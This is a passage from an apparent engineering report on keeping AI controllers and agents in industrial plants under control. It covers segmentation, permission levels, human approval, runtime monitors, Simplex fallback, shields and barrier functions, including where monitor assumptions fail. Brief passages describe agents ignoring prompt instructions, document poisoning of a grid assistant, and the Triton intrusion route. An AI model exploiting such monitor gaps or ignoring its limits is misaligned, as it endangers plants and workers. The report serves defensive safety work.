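This is about eleven times worse than the figure that assumes independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures, as with the pair of shut-off valves.

| Shared fraction β | PFD of the pair | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00010 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.00020 | 2 times worse |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 6 times worse |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 11 times worse |
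| 20% | 0.00206 | 21 times worse |

If β stayed at 10%, improving each protection tenfold, to a PFD of 0.001, would improve the pair only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the protections were independent.

Good data on β are scarce. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* gives the IEC 61508 ranges as 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as valves and sensors. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures with help from operating staff. They suggest values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with the 5% to 7% previously assumed in the industry's data handbook. They conclude that earlier reliability predictions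 for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

Installations varied widely around these averages, with some having no shared failures in certain equipment groups and others a great many. The study also counted failures among components of the same kind, so it doesn't give a β for a burner trip and a relief valve, which have little in common. Their β is probably lower, but even a low β matters. On the invented boiler with learned control, the trip has a PFD of 0.002 and the relief valve 0.01. If 1% of the trip's failures also disabled the relief valve, say because scale blocked the connections of both, the expected rate would rise from two ruptures in 100,000 years to four.

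### Shared causes that an AI introduces

The most direct is shared sensor data. Suppose the owners let the learned controller and the burner trip use one pressure transmitter, and that it drifts low once in 50 years. The controller sees low pressure and adds fuel. The trip sees the same low pressure and does nothing. The demand and the trip's failure arrive together, so only the relief valve is left:

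0.02 a year × 0.01 = 0.0002 ruptures a year.

This cause alone produces ten times the tolerable rate. The beta factor for the trip and relief valve would not include it, because the failure links the trip to the source of the demand.

A model shared through a supplier is harder to see. If the boiler's learned controller and the program that monitors it come from the same supplier, they may have been trained on the same data, and neither would recognize an event missing from that data. Engineers could also introduce the same error into the control logic and the trip logic by using one AI assistant to draft both. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection, and advises owners to have suppliers disclose the AI and allow owners to switch it off. Without that disclosure, an owner might buy two brands of equipment for diversity and get the same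 model in both.

Updates can change many devices at once. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, between 2012 and 2014 intruders hid malware called Havex inside genuine software updates from makers of industrial control systems. They allegedly infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods. An accidental error in a model update would spread the same way. Updating control and protection equipment at different times, with a test in between, gives staff a chance to notice a fault before it affects both.

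An AI supplier can also go out of business. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, asks what happens to a plant if an AI application disappears overnight in a market correction. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, but the question is fair for any owner whose control and monitoring depend on one supplier.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, now known as Triton, on its safety controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) traces their route from the office network through the OT network to the safety system. With the malware, they could stop the controllers from protecting the plant. But a fault in it caused the safety system to shut the plant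 down, twice according to US prosecutors. The investigation that followed exposed the intrusion.

In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) blame poor segmentation of the safety network and poor practices that left the controllers open to reprogramming. They also report that the firm supporting the safety system did not at first recognize the failures as an attack. The plant had separate safety controllers, so a diagram of its logic would have looked sound, but the intruders came through the network and the engineering workstation, two of the items in the table above. An AI agent with access to such a workstation would have the same route to the controllers and could misuse it by mistake.

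The case changed the advice to operators. The FBI now recommends isolated networks for safety systems and one-way gateways for any application that needs their data. It also advises operators to keep engineering workstations off all other networks, audit the physical keys that switch a safety controller into programming mode, and show an alarm on operator screens whenever a controller is in that mode. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend mechanical protection, such as pressure relief valves, which are not connected to any network.

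This work predates Triton. Months before the attack became public, HSE (2017) pointed out that the second edition of IEC 61511 had specific requirements on cyber threats. Designs have not always followed the advice. Integrated systems have become more common since, and in 2022 the FBI warned that vulnerable versions of the controllers Triton targeted were still in use. Evans and Buttrick (2025) announced in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* that British inspectors are now replacing HSE's own guidance with IEC 62443 as their benchmark.

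### Evidence of non-interference

An assessor would start with a failure analysis, in which the engineers assume that each shared item fails and trace the effects on control and protection. They should also assume that the AI can send any value at any speed through every connection it has. If the trip still works under that assumption, nobody needs to understand the neural network to accept the claim. For the physical causes, Hauge and colleagues provide checklists, grouped under design, environment, and operation and maintenance, and a method for turning the answers into a plant-specific β.

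Network tests check whether the installed equipment matches the analysis. On the hypothetical boiler, testers could try to reach every address in the safety zone from the learned controller's computer. They could then flood the control network with traffic, feed a high-pressure signal to the trip and time how long the fuel valve takes to close. Such tests can disturb a running plant, so they are best done before start-up or during a planned outage.

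Configuration records show which configuration the testers examined. ENISA recommends recording the accountable organization, the boundaries, the safety designation, all access points and the data flows through each access point for every zone and conduit. The assessor can compare these records with the actual firewall rules, user accounts, software versions and key positions. Backups need a separate check because ENISA warns that backup connections from many zones may lead to a single backup zone, bypassing the segmentation. A firewall's security certificate is evidence only of what the product can do, since the site's staff decide how to configure it.

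Finally, someone has to inspect the plant in person, following the cables and opening the cabinets. They may find a forgotten modem, a fuse that feeds both systems or a contractor's laptop plugged into two networks. These may not appear on any drawing, and a network scan would miss the fuse. Even a thorough inspection can't prove that no path exists between the systems, only that competent people looked for one and closed those they found. If doubt remains about a shared item, the analyst can raise β in the calculation or give one of the two layers no credit.

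## Limiting the AI's permissions and keeping human approval

Separation keeps the AI away from the burner trip, but the hypothetical learned controller still sends firing rates to the PLC. The owners have to decide how much it may change those rates, how quickly, and whether a person must approve first.

### Five levels of authority

An AI in a plant may be allowed to read data, advise an operator, change a setting within a range, drive equipment directly or rewrite the control logic. Each further permission removes something that might have corrected a mistake. An operator can reject bad advice. If the AI changes a setting itself, a conventional control loop still sits between that setting and the equipment. An AI that positions a valve directly replaces that loop, and one that can rewrite the control logic could delete the limits on its own commands.

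| Authority | What the plant enforces outside the AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Read-only account or one-way link | Attempts to write from the AI's account fail |
| Advise | No command path; operators enter values themselves | Every change in the log carries an operator's name |
| Change a setting within a range | The PLC checks the value, its rate of change and its age | The PLC rejects test values that are too high, too fast or too old |
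| Drive equipment directly | The same checks on valve positions; interlocks; an operator's stop button | Interlocks work while testers send the worst possible commands; a timed return to conventional control |
| Rewrite control logic | No right to load programs; an engineer reviews, tests and loads each change | Signed approvals; the installed program matches the approved one |

The boiler's controller is at the third level, because the PLC still moves the fuel valve. For AI that updates control logic, CISA recommends using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of plant state to decide when a person must step in.

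### Limits on a learned controller

If the engineers let the controller set the boiler's firing rate between 30% and 80% of maximum, the PLC should enforce that range, because a faulty update could remove a limit inside the AI's own software. It is better for the PLC to reject a value outside the range, keep the last good one and raise an alarm if the rejections continue. If it trimmed 95% to 80% instead, the boiler would run at the top of its permitted range and nobody would know that the controller had sent a higher value. Testers should try malformed values as well as large ones. Many computers treat any comparison with the special value "not a number" as false, so a rule that rejects values above 80 would let it through.

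A rate limit controls how fast the setting can move. At two percentage points a minute, a rise from 40% to 80% takes 20 minutes, which gives operators time to notice. Applying the same limit to decreases would make the hospital scenario worse, because the controller could not cut the fire quickly when the load disappeared. The boiler therefore needs a much higher rate limit for decreases than for increases. Fixed limits also do not adjust to the state of the boiler. A firing rate of 80% may be fine on a cold morning and dangerous just after a large customer disconnects, so some plants add monitors that use current readings to calculate when to take over.

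Operators can also give the AI controller permission that expires. They might grant it for one eight-hour shift, after which the PLC returns to its conventional set point unless someone renews the permission. This prevents a trial from becoming permanent simply because nobody ended it. The PLC should also return to conventional control when the controller's messages stop, when the PLC has rejected several values in a row, or when an operator presses the stop button. CISA advises owners to set the thresholds for this return in advance and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their incident plans.

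Returning to the conventional loop can itself upset the process. If the controller had set the firing rate at 75% and the conventional loop starts at 50%, the pressure will drop sharply. The conventional loop should start from the current firing rate and change it gradually. Staff also need to test the loop regularly, since one that has been idle for a year may no longer suit the boiler.

### Limits on an AI agent

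A numerical range restricts little of what an AI agent can do with its software tools, so engineers can instead write an allow-list, which names the tools and commands the agent may use and blocks everything else. An agent at the boiler house might have permission to read pressure trends, search manuals and draft maintenance orders, but not to change set points or silence alarms. A gateway between the agent and the plant's software has to enforce the list, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt. The gateway must also check what each command contains, because a single permitted tool that runs any script could give the agent nearly every power the engineers meant to withhold.

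*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *bounded deployment* for AI with deliberately limited authority, connections and possible consequences. The definition includes restricted tools and permissions, isolation, human approval and a way to undo what the AI has done. Undoing works for a draft maintenance order but often not for a physical action such as releasing steam. An agent may also do harm through a series of individually permitted actions.

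CISA wants logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If an agent works through an operator's login, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator made a change, approved it or never saw it. For an approved action, the log should name the AI that proposed it and the person who accepted it. It should also record the time of the proposal and of the approval, because an approval two seconds after the proposal probably involved little checking.

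### Early deployments: Google and Yokogawa

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the AI could achieve similar savings without manual work. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of possible actions, discarded those with low confidence and sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints before acting on it. Operators set the limits and could switch back to conventional rules at any time.

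The energy saving grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The engineers had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting a smaller saving, and planned to widen the range. Gamble and Gao give no figures for the range and mention no outside body that approved the change.

In the chemical plant case, a controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a JSR plant for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa had trained it in a plant simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes between AI that suggests set points, AI that enters them and AI that operates valves directly, as this controller did. Before handing over control, the companies checked it against past data, including data from periods with problems, and then against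 live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, reports that the plant's operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. For six months, they reviewed the AI's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI took direct control only after this period, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active, and the operators could stop it.

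ENEOS Materials, which took over the JSR business, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after a field test of almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam use than under manual control. The plant's owner approved the controller. Japan's economy ministry had subsidized the project under an industrial safety programme, but the subsidy did not certify the controller.

An ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global said that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. That is a good record for one column, but four years is only about 35,000 hours. For an ordinary control system, analysts may assume at best one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

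### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Yokogawa and Aramco announced that several reinforcement-learning controllers, like the one at ENEOS, were running the acid gas removal process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) calls them "AI agents", but they do not use a language model. They control the process directly, and the engineers introduced them in three phases. In early results, use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, fell by 10% to 15%, and electricity use fell by about 5%. Operators also intervene much less often. The announcement refers to the plant's existing safety functions but does not give numerical limits or identify who approved the system.

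In a July 2026 reactor experiment, a learned model had less authority over a more sensitive process. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a reinforcement-learning model adjusted an auxiliary control rod to correct small power fluctuations in PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The commands came from computers in Idaho through a cloud service in Virginia. The reactor's own safety systems could override the model throughout. The laboratory says this approach aligns with the US nuclear regulator's requirements but cites no specific approval.

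AI agents based on language models are also used in grid operations, with much less authority. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO managers Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot project to help coordinate these outages. The agents were in production by the summer of 2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, who works for OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO.

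One agent analyses the next day's outage requests each night, another answers questions about procedures, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Some agents start work on their own when an event occurs, but CAISO's reviewers keep final authority over the outages. Latitude Media reports that the agents run inside OATI's data centres, where CAISO's data already was. The nightly analysis takes less than eight minutes, whereas CAISO's teams take around 40 hours to review the requests for each outage day.

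Khuhro gives no figure for problems that the agents missed. When an audience asked a panel of developers and users how to test for such misses, the panel's suggestions included comparing with older methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. That defence could weaken if reviewers save time by checking less themselves.

Similar products are reaching chemical plants. In September 2026, the company ControlRooms launched agents that look for abnormal readings before conventional alarms sound and help staff troubleshoot, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

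### The proposed "bright line"

A working group of control-system suppliers has proposed criteria for which kinds of AI may act alone. The criteria depend on how critical the controlled system is and whether the AI is generative, like a language model, or a machine-learning system the suppliers consider deterministic. The International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, published the criteria in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) but has not adopted them as its official position.

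| Criticality of the system | Generative AI | Deterministic machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as nuclear safety systems | Guides an operator, who decides | May act alone, including in advanced safety instrumented systems |
| Middle | Suggests actions to an operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The suppliers call the operator who makes the decision a "command broker". They draw the bright line between the highest and middle levels, but their table also requires a human decision for generative AI at the middle level.

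The criteria are easy to apply and would keep an AI agent from operating a critical breaker by itself. Their weakness is that they rely on determinism. Determinism lets engineers repeat a test on a neural network, but a repeatable output can still be unsafe. The working group also says that machine learning systems may keep adjusting as they run, which would make the tests less repeatable.

In an invented case from the same document, a grid operator follows an AI assistant's advice, based on a machine-learning forecast, and raises the load limit for a car-charging station. The forecast is wrong, and the overloaded feeder disconnects. The criteria would have allowed the forecasting software to act alone, and having a person make the decision did not prevent the failure. The proposed remedy is an automatic check against live grid data.

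CISA's December 2025 guidance is more cautious about learned controllers. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions and recommends limiting active control by any AI without a human in the loop. If an AI only advises, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The guidance is voluntary, and "in the loop" can mean different things. At ENEOS, people first approved every setting, but later they only watched the AI and could stop it. Under the second arrangement, a harmful command can take effect before anyone reacts.

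### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

If the hypothetical boiler controller proposed a new firing rate every minute, an operator would have to review 1,440 proposals a day, which is unworkable. One every 15 minutes would be 96 a day, or about 35,000 a year. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would cause a demand on the burner trip if the operator accepted it.

| Dangerous proposals the operator misses | Demands a year |
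|---|---|
| All (no effective review) | 35 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.35 |

If the operator missed one dangerous proposal in ten, the failure rate HSE usually assumes for responding to an alarm, the boiler would place more than one demand a year on the trip, which is more than the engineers specified it for. The operator may miss more than that, because a dangerous proposal looks like the other 95 that day, with no alarm to signal that something is wrong.

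Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. It leads to *commission errors*, in which someone follows wrong advice, and *omission errors*, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured commission errors among people at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants made an identification, received AI advice that contradicted it and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. The experiment did not test omission errors, which may matter more in a quiet control room.

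The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen where accepting takes one button press but rejecting requires filling in a form would therefore be a poor design.

Language models explain their recommendations fluently, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative. It also notes that wrong AI prompts have led radiologists and pathologists to reverse correct diagnoses. Physicians in a randomized study showed automation bias when a language model was wrong, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. Thapa and colleagues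 describe how this could happen on a power grid if an attacker corrupts the documents that an AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it appears to follow procedure.

Correct advice can speed up decisions. In the shape-sorting experiments of *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants processed information more efficiently with valid cues than with invalid ones. They also relied more on the automation when the task was difficult, which is when an operator most needs an independent view. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites earlier work in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and other work in which it reduced reliance.

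Loss of manual skill is harder to quantify. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment without it, but does not estimate how quickly. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites research on automation in which users cross-checked information less often. Skill loss matters at the ENEOS column because conventional controllers had never managed this task, so returning to the old arrangement means people adjusting the two valves by hand. At one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, operators have missed about 140,000 rounds of practice in four years of AI control.

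### Making approval effective

Defenders of human approval can point out that many experiments used people with little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had experts doing work that matched their jobs. Three studies with similar conditions did find bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Plant operators are experts, know their equipment and may be hurt if it fails, so error rates from online volunteers probably overstate theirs. But few experiments reproduce the conditions of working many night shifts in which nothing goes wrong.

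Interface design and training can also help. Operators could enter their own firing rate before seeing the AI's, which would show whether they had formed a view. The screen could display the pressure margin next to the proposal and make rejection as easy as acceptance. CISA suggests teaching staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, and giving them clear procedures for intervening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. A training period should therefore include some wrong advice, because operators could stop checking after six months of good recommendations.

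A control-room simulator would be a good place to measure the result. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare four kinds of operator support, including an AI adviser. The study divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into groups of 23. Each person dealt with three faults at a simulated formaldehyde plant, including one that set off a flood of alarms. The researchers recorded reaction times, alarms and whether the plant stayed safe. The boiler's owners could run a similar trial with their own operators and slip dangerous proposals in among the normal ones.

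To support a claim of one miss in a hundred with 95% confidence, operators in such a trial would have to catch about 300 dangerous proposals in a row. Without results of that kind, an analyst should assume that operators miss at least one in ten. Even that assumption is justified only if the operator has time to check and can see readings that do not come through the AI. An operator whose only information is the AI's summary is not an independent layer of protection and should get no credit in the calculation.

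## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor is a simple program that checks the AI's outputs or the state of the plant during operation and can overrule the AI. It can check a new firing rate every minute, which no operator can do. When it overrules the AI, a conventional controller, called the fallback controller, takes over. With this design, the engineers need to verify only the monitor and the fallback controller. Their proof holds as long as the plant behaves as their model predicts.

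### The Simplex architecture

Many of these designs derive from the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as a software architecture for process control. It combines a *complex controller*, which performs well but has not been verified, with a *baseline controller*, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A *decision module* reads the state of the plant in every control cycle and chooses between them. In the invented boiler example, the complex controller would be the learned controller, the baseline controller would be the conventional pressure loop, and the decision module would be a short program on the PLC.

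The decision module must switch to the baseline controller before the plant reaches its limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It is already too late for braking to prevent a crash. A state is *recoverable* if the baseline controller can take over there and keep the plant within its limits from then on. A boiler at 19 bar is probably in a recoverable state if its fire is low, but may not be if the fire is full and the load is falling.

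In each cycle, the decision module predicts the effect of the complex controller's next command. It accepts the command if the plant would stay within its limits during the cycle and be in a recoverable state at the end. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, every accepted command leaves it in a recoverable state, so the baseline controller can always keep it within its limits. This holds however the complex controller chooses its commands, so the argument requires no proof about the neural network itself.

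Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, but this may be intractable for a complicated plant, and the result often excludes many safe states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback controller in every cycle and check that it would bring the plant to a known safe condition. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulated recovery is more sensitive to noise and model errors.

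Simplex also needs a baseline controller that can perform the task. At the ENEOS distillation column, conventional controllers had never managed to do so, so a monitor could only hand control to the operators or trigger a shutdown, which is not a safe option for some services.

### When the boiler's monitor must act

Suppose the pressure in the hypothetical boiler can rise by at most 0.5 bar a second. Once the monitor reacts, the fallback controller needs 4 seconds to stop the rise, because the fuel valve has to close and the hot furnace goes on making steam. The sensor may be wrong by 0.3 bar. To keep the pressure from exceeding 20 bar, the monitor must act by a reading of

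20 − (0.5 × 4) − 0.3 = 17.7 bar.

At that reading the true pressure could already be 18.0 bar and could climb another 2 bar before it stops rising. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique with the same logic, in which designers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the maximum rate of change and the length of a time step.

The weak point is the 0.5. The table shows what happens if the real maximum is different.

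| Real maximum rise (bar a second) | Highest pressure if the monitor acts at 17.7 bar | Reading at which it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| 0.6 | 20.4 | 17.3 |
| 0.8 | 21.2 | 16.5 |
| 1.0 | 22.0 | 15.7 |

If the pressure rose at 0.6 bar a second, it could pass 20 bar even with the monitor and the fallback controller both working as designed, unless the burner trip or the relief valve stopped it. The engineers might have taken the figure of 0.5 bar a second from the records of a winter when no hospital disconnected while the fire was high, or from tests done before a new burner was installed. Underestimating the takeover time has a similar effect, since each extra second adds half a bar.

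A fixed threshold can also trigger earlier than necessary, because it is set for the fastest possible rise even when the fire is low. A monitor that takes the proposed command into account can wait longer before intervening.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor of this kind in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They trained a neural network to control the voltage of a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid (a small local grid) and used a conventional controller as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicted the safety margin one step ahead and subtracted the largest possible error in its prediction.

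To see how early the module intervened, the researchers replaced the network with a program that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched to the fallback controller after 127 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. The trained network settled the voltage faster than the fallback controller, in 68 milliseconds instead of 102 in the simplest set-up, and caused no takeovers in 100 ordinary runs. But each run lasted ten seconds, so the 100 runs covered less than 17 minutes of operation, far too little to estimate how often takeovers would occur in a year.

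### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, engineers call a similar safeguard a shield. It checks each action the learned program proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a rule. Developers can also use a shield during training, so the program can experiment without doing damage. If they remove it afterwards, they lose its direct enforcement of the rules, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out.

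Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, put a shield around a program that operates a simulated transmission grid. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its rated load, it blocked the action and did nothing instead. These are the averages from tests in which the grid lost a line:

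| Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Highest line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the simpler program's survival time, but lines still became overloaded. One likely reason is that blocking a bad action does not relieve an overload that the lost line has already caused. Doing nothing is therefore a poor fallback when the plant is already in an unsafe state. The figures deserve some caution because Malik's paper gives conflicting accounts of what the shield does after it blocks an action. On a larger grid, the learned program also survived all 200 steps without any shield.

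### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Engineers define a safety margin *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

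For the boiler, let *h* be 20 bar minus the pressure, and let α be 0.1 per second. At 18 bar, *h* is 2 bar, so α*h* is 0.2 bar a second. If the learned controller's command would raise the pressure by 0.5 bar a second, the rate of change of *h* plus α*h* is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Because this is negative, the filter rejects the command and substitutes the closest one that satisfies the condition, a firing rate that raises the pressure by 0.2 bar a second. At 19 bar, the filter would allow the pressure to rise by at most 0.1 bar a second.

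Hobbs and colleagues note that such filters avoid the abrupt changes of a Simplex switch but usually need more computing power. The *h* in this example is also too simple for a real boiler because it treats the pressure as responding at once to the fuel valve, whereas the fallback controller needs 4 seconds to stop a rise. A valid margin would have to account for the heat already in the furnace. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge is finding a valid *h* for a plant whose actuators have limits.

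Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, encountered those limits in a simulated 39-bus power grid. Their filters supervised conventional inverter controls, not an AI, and had to keep the frequency within 0.07 Hz of its nominal value. The filters kept the frequency inside that band after sudden load increases totalling 525 MW, which made it fall below the band at several inverters when no filters were used. With the inverters' power limited, two inverters could not deliver what their filters requested, and the frequency at one of them left the band.

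The filters also failed if they reacted too slowly. Violations appeared once the filter time constant exceeded about 0.012 seconds, and they grew as it increased further. They began at smaller time constants in a detailed model of the grid than in the simplified design model, so an assessor who saw only the design model's results could have accepted a filter that was too slow. Making a filter faster is not simple, because the filter needs the rate of change of the frequency, and *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating this directly from the measurements can amplify their noise.

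### A learned controller for a reactor

*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) describes neural networks trained to imitate a conventional optimizer that adjusts the boron in the water of a simulated pressurized-water reactor as power demand changes. Two of the three researchers work at the French reactor company Framatome.

In 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs, the networks acting alone broke a strict limit on the distribution of power in the core in 2% to 8% of runs, depending on their design. More accurate networks were not always safer. The network that copied the optimizer most closely broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, compared with 2.2% for a slightly less accurate one.

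The researchers then had each network supply only a first guess, which the optimizer refined. No run broke the limit with three of the four networks, and 0.4% of runs did with the fourth. The optimizer completes every decision, so this is not a Simplex switch. Adding the optimizer also gave up most of the networks' speed advantage. A 48-hour run took 348 seconds with the optimizer alone, about 20 with a network alone and about 290 with the two together.

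### ASTM F3269

Plant engineers who want a model for certifying such designs can look to aviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), with the number F3269, sets out requirements for aircraft that contain functions nobody has assured by the usual methods, including machine learning. Its terms translate easily to the invented boiler:

| Term in F3269 | Role | At the boiler |
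|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The part without accepted assurance | Learned controller |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use them | Program that rejects impossible or inconsistent readings |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who is in control | Check on pressure and commands |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe after a takeover | Conventional pressure loop |
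| Trigger threshold | Point at which the monitor acts | 17.7 bar |
| Predefined bounds | Limits that the system must never cross | 20 bar |

Crossing the threshold is part of normal operation, but if the system crosses the bounds, the whole arrangement has failed, even if every component met its specification.

The designer must identify the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which the recovery function can handle it, and may use the system only where the two overlap. If engineers had tuned the boiler's conventional loop only for loads above 30%, the learned controller could not run below 30% either, however good the monitor was. The designer must also quantify every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ensure that switching to the recovery function does not upset the system. A safety assessment determines how rigorously the developers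 must build the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. ASTM also advises against using these safeguards to make up for a badly designed complex function.

Owners could update the AI without repeating the whole approval, which ASTM lists as a benefit of these systems. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, argues that a widely used way of certifying them violates the conditions for this benefit. In the boiler example, an update could go wrong if the engineers had measured the maximum rise of 0.5 bar a second while an earlier version of the AI was in control, because a retrained version that moves the fuel valve faster could exceed it. They should derive the figure from the boiler's physics and the valve's top speed, which stay the same when the AI changes.

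ASTM wrote F3269 for unmanned aircraft, although it may also suit parts of manned aircraft and aviation ground systems. The boiler's owners could use it as a good checklist, but following it would not get the system approved, and the burner trip would still have to meet IEC 61511.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A pressure monitor reacts only when the safety margin is already shrinking, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs can switch to the fallback controller earlier, when the plant leaves the AI's operating domain (the conditions for which engineers designed, tested and approved it).

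A runtime monitor needs to check combinations of readings as well as whether each reading is within its usual range. The training data for the boiler's AI might include mild days with a low load and cold days with a high load, but no cold day with a low load, such as one when the hospital disconnects. On such a day, both readings would be within their usual ranges even though the combination was absent from the training data.

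Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method that can represent such combinations. It compares a condition with each recorded condition and gives it a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. To combine the scores, it subtracts each from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1, so scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Conditions with a combined score below a threshold count as outside the domain. Engineers decide what share of familiar conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use records they held back to set the threshold accordingly. Christensen and colleagues avoid neural networks as detectors because these would need their own training, assurance and operating domain.

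This kind of calibration controls false alarms but not misses, because it can draw on plentiful familiar data, but nobody has a representative sample of events that have never happened. *Who Improves the Robot?* makes the same point about SAFE, which detects failures in robot tasks. SAFE's calibration limits false alarms on successful runs, under certain statistical assumptions, but does not guarantee that it catches failures.

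Measured miss rates for detectors on industrial plants are hard to find, so the boiler's owners would probably have to determine their own. If the detector checked the plant once a minute and wrongly flagged 1% of familiar conditions as unfamiliar, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, it would still raise one or two. It would have to catch 29 test events in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one unfamiliar event in ten, and that result would apply only to events like those tested.

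### Conservative limits, needless takeovers and repeated switching

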